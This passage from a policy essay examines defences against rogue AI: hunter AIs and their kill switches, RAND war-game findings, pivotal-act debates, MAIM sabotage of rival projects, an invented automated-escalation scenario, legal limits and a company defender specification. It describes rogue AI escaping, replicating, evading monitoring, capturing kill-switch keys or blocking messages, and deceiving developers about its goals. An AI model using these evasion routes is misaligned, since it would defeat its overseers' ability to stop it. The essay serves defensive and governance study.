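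The advantage could also disappear. A rogue AI that had become part of important systems might already control data centres of its own. Vermeer suggests combining his options, for example by releasing AI tools first and then shutting down parts of the internet, but the shutdown could cut the hunter off from its data centres and from the people supervising it.

Removing every copy is much harder than shrinking an outbreak. If a million copies existed and the hunter removed 99.9%, 1,000 would remain, and ten doublings would bring the number back to about a million. Even OpenAI missed a running copy of its own model in July. A hunter would probably have to keep running long after the visible crisis ended, so its controllers would have to keep it under control for all that time.

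Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions but told Keating that he was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check. Vermeer told Keating that against a malevolent AI spread around the world, "we have only bad options left to us".

### Why an off switch is also a weakness

Vermeer says that digital vermin should ideally have a built-in kill switch, so that people could halt them after the crisis. He considers it optional because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it against the vermin. A rogue AI might also find and use a hunter's kill switch.

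The switch has to work on every copy, including copies on machines that the rogue AI controls. The rogue AI could capture a copy and study how it receives the command. If the command were just a secret phrase stored in the program, the rogue AI could extract it from one captured copy and use it to disable them all.

A digital signature would be better. Each copy could check that a command came from the holder of a secret key without containing the key itself. The rogue AI would then have to steal the key, trick the people who hold it or interfere with their messages. How much damage this did would depend on whether the hunter stops when it receives a command or stops unless someone regularly renews its permission to run:

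| Design | If the rogue AI blocks messages | If the rogue AI steals the key |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on command | People cannot stop the hunter | The rogue AI can stop every copy of the hunter |
| Stops unless renewed | The hunter stops when its permission runs out | The rogue AI can keep a faulty hunter running |

An opponent that controls much of the network would probably find it easier to block messages than to steal a well-guarded key. Requiring regular renewal of the hunter's permission would therefore make the hunter easier to defeat, but it is the safer design if the hunter goes wrong. Renewing permission every few days instead of every hour would make brief interruptions harmless but let a faulty hunter run for longer. Vermeer's willingness to do without a switch makes sense only if the people in charge are confident that the vermin would be less dangerous than the rogue AI.

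### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also studied how officials might decide what to do about a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which brings together the heads of the main security departments, and had two hours to advise the president.

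The four groups had 50 places. Current or former government officials filled 17, including seven who had held senior posts, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The last group was all officials, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts.

The exercise began after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country. Similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants had to decide how to respond and how to prevent further attacks. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

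What participants wanted to do depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Favoured response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

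Participants regarded these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation on network security. Participants therefore also suggested measures that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

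Releasing a hunter would not belong on that list. If China were responsible, the hunter would be chasing a rogue AI that did not exist. If a rogue AI were responsible, a hunter that entered Chinese networks uninvited could look like an American attack, and the United States could lose the partner it needed most. Participants in every run thought a back channel to China about rogue AI would be helpful. The United States could use it to warn China about a hunter, though China might not believe the warning.

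In all four runs, once participants knew that the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for a way to counterattack and for rules of engagement suited to an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. They also wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

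That last request may be the hardest to meet. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert warned that an AI system could start a war that nobody wants, and cited the news in September that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Tracing such an intrusion to an American company's machines would not show whether anyone had ordered it.

The exercise is good evidence that attribution would shape the decision, since the pattern appeared in all four runs. It is much weaker evidence on whether any response would work, because no rogue AI fought back. The second half was also easier than a real crisis, in which officials might never confirm who was responsible. Vermeer helped write the report, so the participants' wish for a means of counterattack is not independent support for his paper.

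Another set of RAND exercises suggests that officials might disagree even about whether an emergency had begun. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that a dominant issue in all three sessions was when AI-enabled attacks stop being a routine problem and become a national crisis. Someone would have to settle that question before releasing a hunter, and the rogue AI would have more time to spread while officials debated it.

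### Stopping dangerous AI before anyone builds it

Vermeer's hunter would target an AI that was already out of control. An older and more radical proposal is to use a powerful AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls an action on that scale a "pivotal act". The term commonly means an action that ends the period in which a single developer's AI could kill everyone.

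Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that such an act might be necessary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In Yudkowsky's view, people cannot simply decide not to build it, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. A careful developer that reached AGI first would therefore gain only a little time before a careless one caught up.

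Yudkowsky also argues that no "pivotal weak act" exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to stop everyone else's projects. His example of an act that would be enough is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run most AI models. This is a stronger form of the conflict between capability and control, since Vermeer thinks extra computing power might let a constrained hunter win.

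While a hunter would destroy harmless systems only by mistake, burning every GPU would deliberately destroy mostly harmless property because some of it might later run a dangerous AI. BrickerBot's author used similar reasoning to justify disabling insecure cameras and routers.

### Critch's objections and the replies

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had criticised such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), published that April, two months before *AGI Ruin*. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably cause it. But he denies that the first developer must therefore shut down the others by force. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who could then help to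 regulate the technology.

Critch also thinks the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. Rival companies would fear an attack and race to build the technology first. The company would have to hire people willing to invade other people's property, who would find it hard to work with outsiders and might come to distrust one another. If the company ever had the technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. The AI might also be deceiving them about its goals.

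Critch objects mainly to AGI companies holding this power. He supports developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet, but does not want those companies to plan them. The same distinction makes sense for hunters, because a company with a hunter could use it against competitors, and competitors would have to take that possibility into account even if the company never intended to use it that way.

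One reader replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". People generally favour pivotal acts because they doubt that institutions such as the United Nations will act in time, so this reader considers them pessimistic, not illogical. The reply answers Critch's charge of bad reasoning, but not his warning about races and fear, which would apply even if the pessimists were right about the United Nations.

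Another reader thought that a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. The reader also thought that a potentially dangerous AI should be as weak as possible while still doing its job, much as a phone app should have as few permissions as practical. If governments agreed in advance to let a hunter into their networks, it would need less skill at breaking in, which could ease the conflict between capability and control.

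Critch developed the political side in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* in June 2022. He proposed that many states and companies could together make a change that would be too dangerous for one of them to impose alone. His example was an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters that would disable any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI.

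Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Other readers wondered how often the system would mistake ordinary activity for a rogue AI, and whether it would fire into China or Russia. One argued that a detector complex enough to recognise rogue AI, and updated often enough to keep up with it, could almost certainly be hacked.

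If the detector monitored a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each year, the network would destroy at least 1,000 harmless computers a year, along with any electronics within range of the pulse. Spreading control across many countries would make it harder for any one of them to abuse the network, but it would not make the detector more accurate.

A defence that reliably stopped any AI once it started to do harm would remove much of the case for a pivotal act. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that such a defence would protect against every developer, including those who use open models, but that the safeguards proposed so far are much too weak.

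Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute now favour a political solution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that governments halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping access to today's safe applications. This is much closer to Critch's distributed process than to one laboratory acting alone. Member governments would still have to decide what to do about a government that refused to join or secretly broke the rules.

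## Sabotage of rival states' AI projects

A government that could not persuade a rival to halt a dangerous AI project might sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that powerful states will do this, and that the threat could keep all of them from racing ahead. It calls the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

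Under MAIM, a state would disable a project with a known owner because of what the project might produce, whereas a hunter/killer AI would chase a rogue AI that was already doing harm.

### Why states might do it

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A likely route to it is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. If a country started a recursion and lost control of it, every other country would be in danger. If it kept control, it might develop weapons that could overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear arsenals. Either way, its rivals would have a reason to stop the project, even if the country promised to use the AI peacefully.

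Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI projects are easy enough to damage for this threat to be credible already. Burying a large data centre could make it take three to five times as long to build, and spies or hackers could still get in. The paper describes an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe actions:

| Step | What the state does | What the victim would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
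| Espionage | Finds out what a rival is developing | Nothing, if it works |
| Covert sabotage | Makes training fail or produce a worse model | Trouble that could be an ordinary fault |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts a data centre or its power supply, or deletes code | The damage, though perhaps not who caused it |
| Physical strike | Attacks a data centre or power plant | An act of force |
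| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI | The start of a war |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment equipment, and consider physical strikes probably unnecessary.

They also set conditions for keeping the standoff stable. Each side should know the escalation ladder and its rival's readiness to use it, so that it does not mistake a limited attack for something larger. States should avoid fortifying their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, because a state that felt safe from sabotage might race. They should build the largest data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from smugglers. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, would help distinguish dangerous projects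 from ordinary commercial services.

Covert sabotage fits badly with the first condition. It works best when the victim blames a bug, but a victim who blames a bug won't take the failure as a warning to stop. A state that expects covert sabotage may also suspect it whenever a training run fails, even though runs fail for many reasons unrelated to sabotage.

### What the critics say

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford finds it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation, and doubts the prediction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that building superintelligence creates the danger of conflict with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's proposals would make the conflict more manageable.

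One dispute is about red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls them unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

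Their reply shows that vague threats can deter, but an attack that blacks out a country is much easier to recognise than a recursion in AI research, because laboratories can automate research gradually. A laboratory where a few people still approved experiments might or might not count as having started a recursion, and its rivals would have to find out how much those people did.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) examines states' limited visibility into rivals' AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could cause miscalculation, but attribute this to the race for superintelligence in general. That is a fair point, but a mistaken belief about a rival does more damage if a state has already prepared an attack.

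Critics also worry that states would strike early. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and MIRI's David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections say it would take months or years. They added that if it proved too fast, inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines.

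Rehman and colleagues raised a further problem, which is that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It might as well continue and hope. Write *V* for the value of success, *p* for the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *X* for whatever sabotage costs the country beyond the project itself. If giving up brings no benefit, continuing is worthwhile when:

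(1 − *p*) × *V* > *p* × *X*

If *X* is zero, continuing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If sabotage has a 90% chance of success, it deters the country only when *X* is more than a ninth of *V*, which is a lot if *V* is the value of world dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja point to consequences that would raise *X*, such as having to harden the project and face further escalation. They also argue that sabotage can be useful without deterring anyone, because it delays the project. It may be better to make giving up more attractive, for example through inspections that assure the country that its rivals have stopped too.

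### If software ordered the sabotage

Neither *Superintelligence Strategy* nor the reply to its critics proposes letting software decide when to attack. The AI inspectors in *Superintelligence Strategy* would only report, and the paper lists human control over military AI among the remaining hard problems. But a government that feared a fast recursion might be tempted to automate the decision to attack.

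Speed is a weak reason to automate sabotage. Even the fastest recursion that Abecassis describes would take days, which is long enough to consult a president and debate the evidence, whereas a Patriot crew may have only a minute to stop a missile. Defending a data centre against sabotage is more urgent, because an intruder can do lasting damage in minutes. Automatic defence is therefore more likely than automatic sabotage, and sabotage that people had carefully approved could still trigger an automatic response.

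Automation would also make vague red lines harder to use. Programmers could give the software a fixed threshold, but a rival might discover it and stay just below it. They could instead let an AI model judge each case, but then even the government using it might not know what would trigger an attack. Diplomats can clarify an ambiguous threat over months of talks, but they would not have that time if the software attacked as soon as it judged that a rival had crossed the line.

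Sabotage tools also create an incentive to act early, because a state would have to gain access to a rival's systems in advance, and the rival could find and close that access at any time. Software ordered to act before losing its access might mistake routine maintenance for an imminent loss of access and attack.

### MonsterMind

Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described an earlier plan for automatic counterattack in an interview with James Bamford that Wired published in August 2014. He said the agency was developing a programme called MonsterMind. According to Zetter (2014), its algorithms would search huge stores of metadata, the records of who communicated with whom and when, to learn how normal traffic differed from an attack. The programme would then block foreign attacks automatically and could also strike back.

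Snowden warned that a counterattack might hit an innocent party, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report details NSA plans for cyberwarfare tool*. The Moscow Times' *Snowden* (2014) reported his fear that a misfire could provoke a war between the United States and Russia. He also objected that the NSA would first need secret access to virtually all private communications entering the country from abroad, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*.

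There is little evidence for MonsterMind. Many outlets covered it, but they all relied on Snowden's interview, so their agreement adds little. Snowden described the programme as still in development, and Zetter noted that details were scant. The NSA declined to discuss specifics. No public document seems to show how MonsterMind would have chosen its targets, whether a person could have stopped it or whether the NSA ever finished it. It is reasonable to believe that the agency considered something like it, but MonsterMind provides no evidence about how well automatic counterattack works.

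### A false alarm, minute by minute

Suppose countries A and B both have automatic systems with permission to act abroad. The following sequence is invented, but each step resembles a mistake that people or software have already made.

1. At 02:00 a laboratory in B starts a large but ordinary training run. A's monitoring system wrongly classifies it as the start of an intelligence recursion.
2. At 02:01 A's system begins covert sabotage of the run, the mildest attack its operators have authorised. Nobody reviews the decision.
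3. At 02:05 B's defender detects the tampering and traces it to a server in A. An intruder with this access could spoil one training run or wreck the whole data centre, and the defender has no way to tell which is coming.
4. At 02:06 B's defender disables the server. It belongs to a cloud company that also hosts medical records, and several hospitals in A lose access to them.
5. At 02:07 the system that protects A's networks detects an attack on hospitals and traces it to B. It treats the alarm from 02:00 as further evidence of B's hostility and cuts the power to B's data centre.
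6. By 02:20 officials in both capitals are awake. A's record begins with B's supposed recursion, and B's record begins with A's intrusion.

Only the first alarm was false. B's defender and A's second system each correctly detected an attack, so making either of them more accurate would not have helped. The attack on the hospitals, which A had provoked, also seemed to confirm the original alarm.

A could have ended the sequence at 02:01 by waiting for a person, since the training run lasts weeks and would still have been going in the morning. B could have ended it at 02:06 by blocking the intruder inside its own data centre, which would have protected the training run just as well.

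A simple model shows how such exchanges grow. Let *r* be the chance that an attack provokes a reply, and *k* the severity of each reply compared with the attack it answers. If both stay constant, the expected harm from the whole exchange, counting the first attack as 1, is:

1 + *rk* + (*rk*)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *rk*), provided that *rk* is below 1

| Chance of a reply (*r*) | Severity of each reply (*k*) | Expected total harm |
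|---|---|---|
| 80% | Half the attack | 1.7 |
| 80% | Equal to the attack | 5 |
| 80% | 1.2 times the attack | 25 |
| 80% | 1.5 times the attack | Grows until something else stops it |
| 20% | 1.5 times the attack | 1.4 |

Small differences in severity matter a great deal when replies are likely. A programmer who made each reply slightly more severe than the attack, to discourage the other side, could turn a minor exchange into a disaster. Human review can lower *r*, because a person may decide that the first attack was a mistake. Limiting the permitted response lowers *k*. Governments would not keep either number constant, but two automatic systems might keep both constant until somebody intervened.

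The risk of a mistaken attack also grows with the number of countries involved. If five states each watched the other four, there would be 20 pairs of watcher and target, and the watcher could misread the target in any of them. If each pair produced one mistaken attack every 20 years, the world would average one a year.

### What the law requires before a state hits back

International law allows some retaliation that stops short of force, known as countermeasures. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break a state's obligations to another state, but the law excuses it because the other state broke its obligations first. The standard statement of the rules is a set of articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts widely rely on them.

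| Requirement | Meaning | Can a fast automatic system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A prior wrong | The other state has already broken an international obligation | Hardly, because this is a legal judgement as well as a technical one |
| Attribution | That state is responsible for the act | Hardly, because the source of an attack does not show who ordered it |
| Proportion | The response is commensurate with the injury | Partly, since operators can limit the response but may not know the injury for days |
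| Notice | The victim first calls on the other state to stop, announces the countermeasure and offers to negotiate | Usually only by relying on an exception for urgent measures |
| Reversibility | The measure is temporary and, as far as possible, lets normal relations resume | Yes, if it can only do things such as suspend a connection |

The notice requirement is a limited obstacle, because the articles allow urgent countermeasures that a state needs to protect its rights. Britain's attorney general also said in 2018 that a victim need not always give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion. A system could send a warning automatically, but a warning that arrives one second before an attack leaves the other state no time to comply.

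Attribution is much harder. Although OpenAI and Hugging Face cooperated, they needed four days after the July intrusion became public to establish whose models were responsible. Even correctly identifying the source may not establish a state's responsibility, because a state is generally responsible only for its own agencies and for people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. The OpenAI model's intrusion into Australian government servers, for example, would not by itself have entitled Australia to take countermeasures against the United States. Some governments think a state must also take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm from its territory, but they disagree about how far this duty applies online.

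An honest mistake about these facts does not excuse a state. Under the commission's commentary, a state that relies on its own assessment acts at its own risk and may be responsible for an unlawful act if the assessment is wrong. A system's 99% confidence would therefore be a poor defence for a government if the system turned out to be wrong.

A more basic legal difficulty for MAIM is that no general rule of international law forbids a country to train a superintelligent AI. The law of countermeasures does not cover sabotage carried out before any breach. A state could instead plead necessity, which requires no earlier wrong, but it would have to show a grave and imminent peril and no other way to avert it. Physical strikes would be even harder to justify, because countermeasures may not involve force, and the UN Charter allows force without the Security Council's approval only in self-defence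 against an armed attack. Many governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run is hard to describe as one, or as hostile intent under military rules of engagement.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments recognise the danger. A treaty would be a safer way to change them. If states agreed to ban certain training runs, a secret run would be the prior wrong that the law requires, and they could also agree on who decides whether one had taken place.

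### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) records the Chinese announcement. The two governments' passages, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American text calls the subject "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so these are parallel announcements and not a signed text.

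Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It attributes this position only to Xi and does not mention military decisions. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a stronger claim, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

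| Date in 2026 | Statement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September 25–26 | The countries will hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents | Written by both governments |
| September 26 | Their militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible | Written in China's list |
| November 19 | The countries should ensure that AI remains under human control | Written in China's account as Xi's view |
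| November 20 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Spoken by Bessent in an interview |

The channel could be useful after an accident. If an American company's agents escaped into Chinese networks, for example, officials could explain what had happened and help stop them before China concluded it was under attack. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had discussed early warnings of this kind before the summit. But neither government's announcement defines an incident or specifies who will answer a call and how quickly.

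The channel would be much less useful in a case of covert sabotage. In the invented sequence, A could reassure B only by admitting that it had broken into B's data centre, and B would have little reason to believe that the attack was limited. Most of the damage was also done before anyone could have made a call. A channel between officials can prevent escalation only if the automatic systems act slowly enough for them to use it.

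Bessent's statement addresses that problem more directly, but Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. A human could be "involved" by approving each attack, by watching a system that attacks automatically, or by having switched that system on months earlier. The first reading would rule out an automatic counterattack like the one Snowden described, but the last would allow it.

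## How the rules, oversight and tests could be written

A company can define human involvement much more precisely than Washington and Beijing did, because it owns the machines and employs the people. The design below is for an invented company whose defender watches the AI agents on the company's network. The company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of them hostile. It uses the detector from the base-rate example at the start, so it gets about 1,010 alarms a day, about 1% of them correct.

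### The specification

An instruction to stop "unauthorised AI" would be a poor start. The defender often can't tell whether a model, a script or a person is behind a session. An employee's unregistered writing assistant would count as a target, while a thief's ordinary script would not. The illustration instead requires harmful conduct and a lack of permission for it:

| Part | Rule in the illustration |
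|---|---|
| Target | A session that uses someone else's credentials, sends company data to an unapproved destination, interferes with monitoring or copies itself to another machine, and has no recorded permission to do so |
| Allowed before review | Pause the session, or suspend its credentials if past alarms of the same kind justify it |
| Allowed only with a person's approval | Isolate a machine, cancel credentials permanently or delete a program |
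| Never allowed | Enter a machine outside the network, or change the defender's own instructions, permissions or logs |
| Protected systems | For login servers, backups, safety equipment, the emergency administrator's account and the defender's own machines, the defender may only raise an alarm |
| Places | Machines that the company owns or rents, in countries where its lawyers have approved the defender's use; if the location is unknown, the defender may only raise an alarm |
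| Expiry | Every action taken before review ends after 60 minutes unless a person renews it |
| Rate limit | After 100 pauses in an hour, the defender stops pausing and calls a manager |

Both halves of the target definition are necessary. A nightly backup copies a lot of data, but it has permission to. Staff sometimes forget to register things, so a missing permission is weak evidence by itself, like the missing reply from the Tornado.

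*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested a way to enforce such a list outside the model. A model investigates an alert through a limited set of queries and files a structured report. A separate program acts only if the report is complete and requests a listed action. In one trial, harmless monitoring data and signals from malware went to the same outside address through different ports. Blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring, so the model had to tell the two kinds of traffic apart by what they were doing.

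Across 18 trials of one simulated attack, the system blocked and contained the attack 13 times. The program rejected four reports because they were not in the required form, and in one trial the model reported that it had not confirmed an attack. In those five trials the attacker infected seven machines and took four files. In one of the rejected cases, the model had written eight interim reports but no final one. Strict rules about form can therefore let an attack continue, so the company should treat a rejected report as a reason to pause the session and call a person.

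PocketAgents has no time limits on its blocks, and deciding when a block should expire is difficult. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026), whose defence system BlueSTAR uses both fixed rules and a language model, point out that a stolen password remains useful after every visible trace of the theft has gone. Lifting a restriction early lets the attacker back in, while keeping it indefinitely disrupts legitimate work. In the illustration, an unreviewed alarm goes to a manager after 45 minutes, so that a pause doesn't lapse because the review queue is long. If the reviewer confirms an attack, the restriction stays until staff have replaced the credentials.

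### When to act before review

The defender should act before a person has reviewed the alarm if:

*p* × *h* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the alarm is right, *h* is the harm a hostile session does per minute, *t* is the number of minutes until a person would decide, and *C* is the cost of acting against a harmless session. Suppose a hostile session does $1,000 of harm a minute and review takes 50 minutes, so *h* × *t* is $50,000. If *p* is 1%, acting at once prevents an expected $500 of harm. A pause that costs $200 if wrong has an expected cost of $198, so it passes. A deletion that costs $20,000 if wrong has an expected cost of $19,800, so it fails.

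Rearranging the formula gives the lowest *p* at which each action passes, which is *C* ÷ (*C* + *h* × *t*):

| Action | Cost if wrong | Lowest chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the session | $200 | 0.4% |
| Suspend its credentials | $1,000 | 2% |
| Isolate its machine | $5,000 | 9% |
| Delete the program | $20,000 | 29% |

An action that passes the test can still be expensive. About 1,000 wrongful pauses a day would cost this company $200,000, while pausing would prevent about $495,000 of harm.

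The rule could also permit unnecessary deletions when a company is understaffed. If the wait for review grew to more than 33 hours, say over a long weekend, *h* × *t* would be large enough to allow deletion on the same 1% evidence. This happens because the rule compares deletion with doing nothing, even though a pause would already have stopped the harm. The defender should therefore apply the rule to the mildest action that would work, then recalculate using the harm that remains. After a successful pause, the remaining harm is close to zero, which is why the specification leaves deletion to people.

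### Where the rule can go wrong

The company can estimate *p* separately for each kind of alarm, using alarms that people have already reviewed. If 10 of the last 1,000 were right, the true share is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, and a pause passes the rule anywhere in that range. If 1 of the last 100 was right, the range is about 0.03% to 5.4%, and the company can't tell whether a pause passes. A model's stated confidence can replace these counts only if somebody has checked it against them.

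An estimate of *C* can miss rare disasters. Suppose one wrongful pause in 10,000 stops something vital and costs $10 million. The average cost of a wrongful pause then rises from $200 to $1,200, and pausing fails the test by $1,188 to $500. With 1,000 wrongful pauses a day, this would happen about once every ten days, so the company could easily run the defender for a week and conclude that mistakes cost $200. The list of protected systems exists mainly to prevent the defender from causing such disasters, and it is only as good as the company's knowledge of which systems depend on which others.

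A target can also trigger false alarms on purpose. If an attacker made 10,000 harmless sessions look suspicious, *p* would fall to about 0.09% and pausing would fail the test, so a defender that followed the rule would let the real attack continue. A defender that ignored the rule and kept pausing would stop 10,000 harmless sessions, at a cost of $2 million. The rule fails here because it doesn't account for someone triggering alarms deliberately. The rate limit is a crude remedy, but it makes a person consider whether the surge is itself an attack. That person would also have to raise the limit in a real outbreak, when 100 pauses an hour would be far too few.

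### Who reviews the alarms

At 15 minutes each, 1,010 alarms a day take 252.5 hours to review, which is about 32 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, but the real number is higher. Alarms arrive around the clock at about 42 an hour, enough to keep 10.5 people constantly busy. With 11 on duty, a small burst would create a queue that took hours to clear. Thirteen on duty would leave some slack, and covering three shifts seven days a week would take about 55 employees.

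In the outbreak from the base-rate example, the company would need 340 reviewers a day to handle the detector's 10,890 daily alarms. It couldn't hire that many in time, so reviewers would have to approve pauses in groups, such as the pauses of all sessions that contact a particular server, and check a sample from each group.

A language model could sort the alarms before people see them, but it might dismiss real attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this on a simulated network. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. At those rates the invented company would need three or four reviewers a day instead of 32, but the model would dismiss three or four of the ten attacks. The model did better when a fixed policy sent the riskiest alarms straight to analysts and let it dismiss others only if it was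 very confident. Under that policy it dismissed none of the 25 attacks that reached it in three simulated worlds, but it dismissed four attacks in three new worlds. The company could therefore let a model dismiss low-risk alarms, but people should check a sample of what it dismisses.

### Logs, appeal and repair

Before each action, the defender should log its evidence, the estimates of *p* and *C*, the version of its instructions and when the action will expire. The log should be kept on a machine where the defender can add entries but can't change old ones. PocketAgents uses separate labels for a malformed report, a request for an unlisted action, an investigation that ran out of time and a decision not to act. Without these labels, an operator would see only "no block" in all four cases and wouldn't know what to fix.

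When the defender stops a session, the session's owner should immediately receive the reason and the name of someone to contact, unless a person decides that secrecy is necessary. Any appeal should go to a reviewer who had no part in the decision, not back to the defender in the same conversation, because models can be lenient when judging actions they have just taken. If the stopped agent submits its own appeal, a person can read it as evidence, but the defender shouldn't, because an attacker could have planted instructions in it.

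Repairing a wrongful stop means resuming the session from its saved state, restoring its credentials and finding out what work it missed. The security department should pay for the losses out of its own budget. Otherwise the people who set the thresholds would be blamed for missed attacks but wouldn't pay for false alarms, so they would probably set the thresholds too low. The company should also record a permission for the job so that the defender doesn't stop it again every night. The permission needs an expiry date, since an attacker might take over the exempt job.

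Authority to switch the defender off should belong to people outside the security department, for much the same reason. In the illustration, any one of four named operations managers can switch it off, and restarting it takes two of them. While it is off, detection continues and all alarms go to people. Existing pauses last until they expire or somebody ends them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Governments may also want a say in shutdowns. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House on July 23, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill covers companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

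The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the ability to stop a system from running, to cut off all its users or only suspicious accounts, and to shut it down entirely. In writing the rules, the department would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

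Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes interference with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. Once the department determined that one had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

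A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would remain in force. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, though the company could still go to a federal appeals court. Keeping an order in force during an appeal is reasonable in an emergency, but treating silence as a refusal is harder to defend, especially as the bill includes no expiry date for orders and no compensation for mistaken ones.

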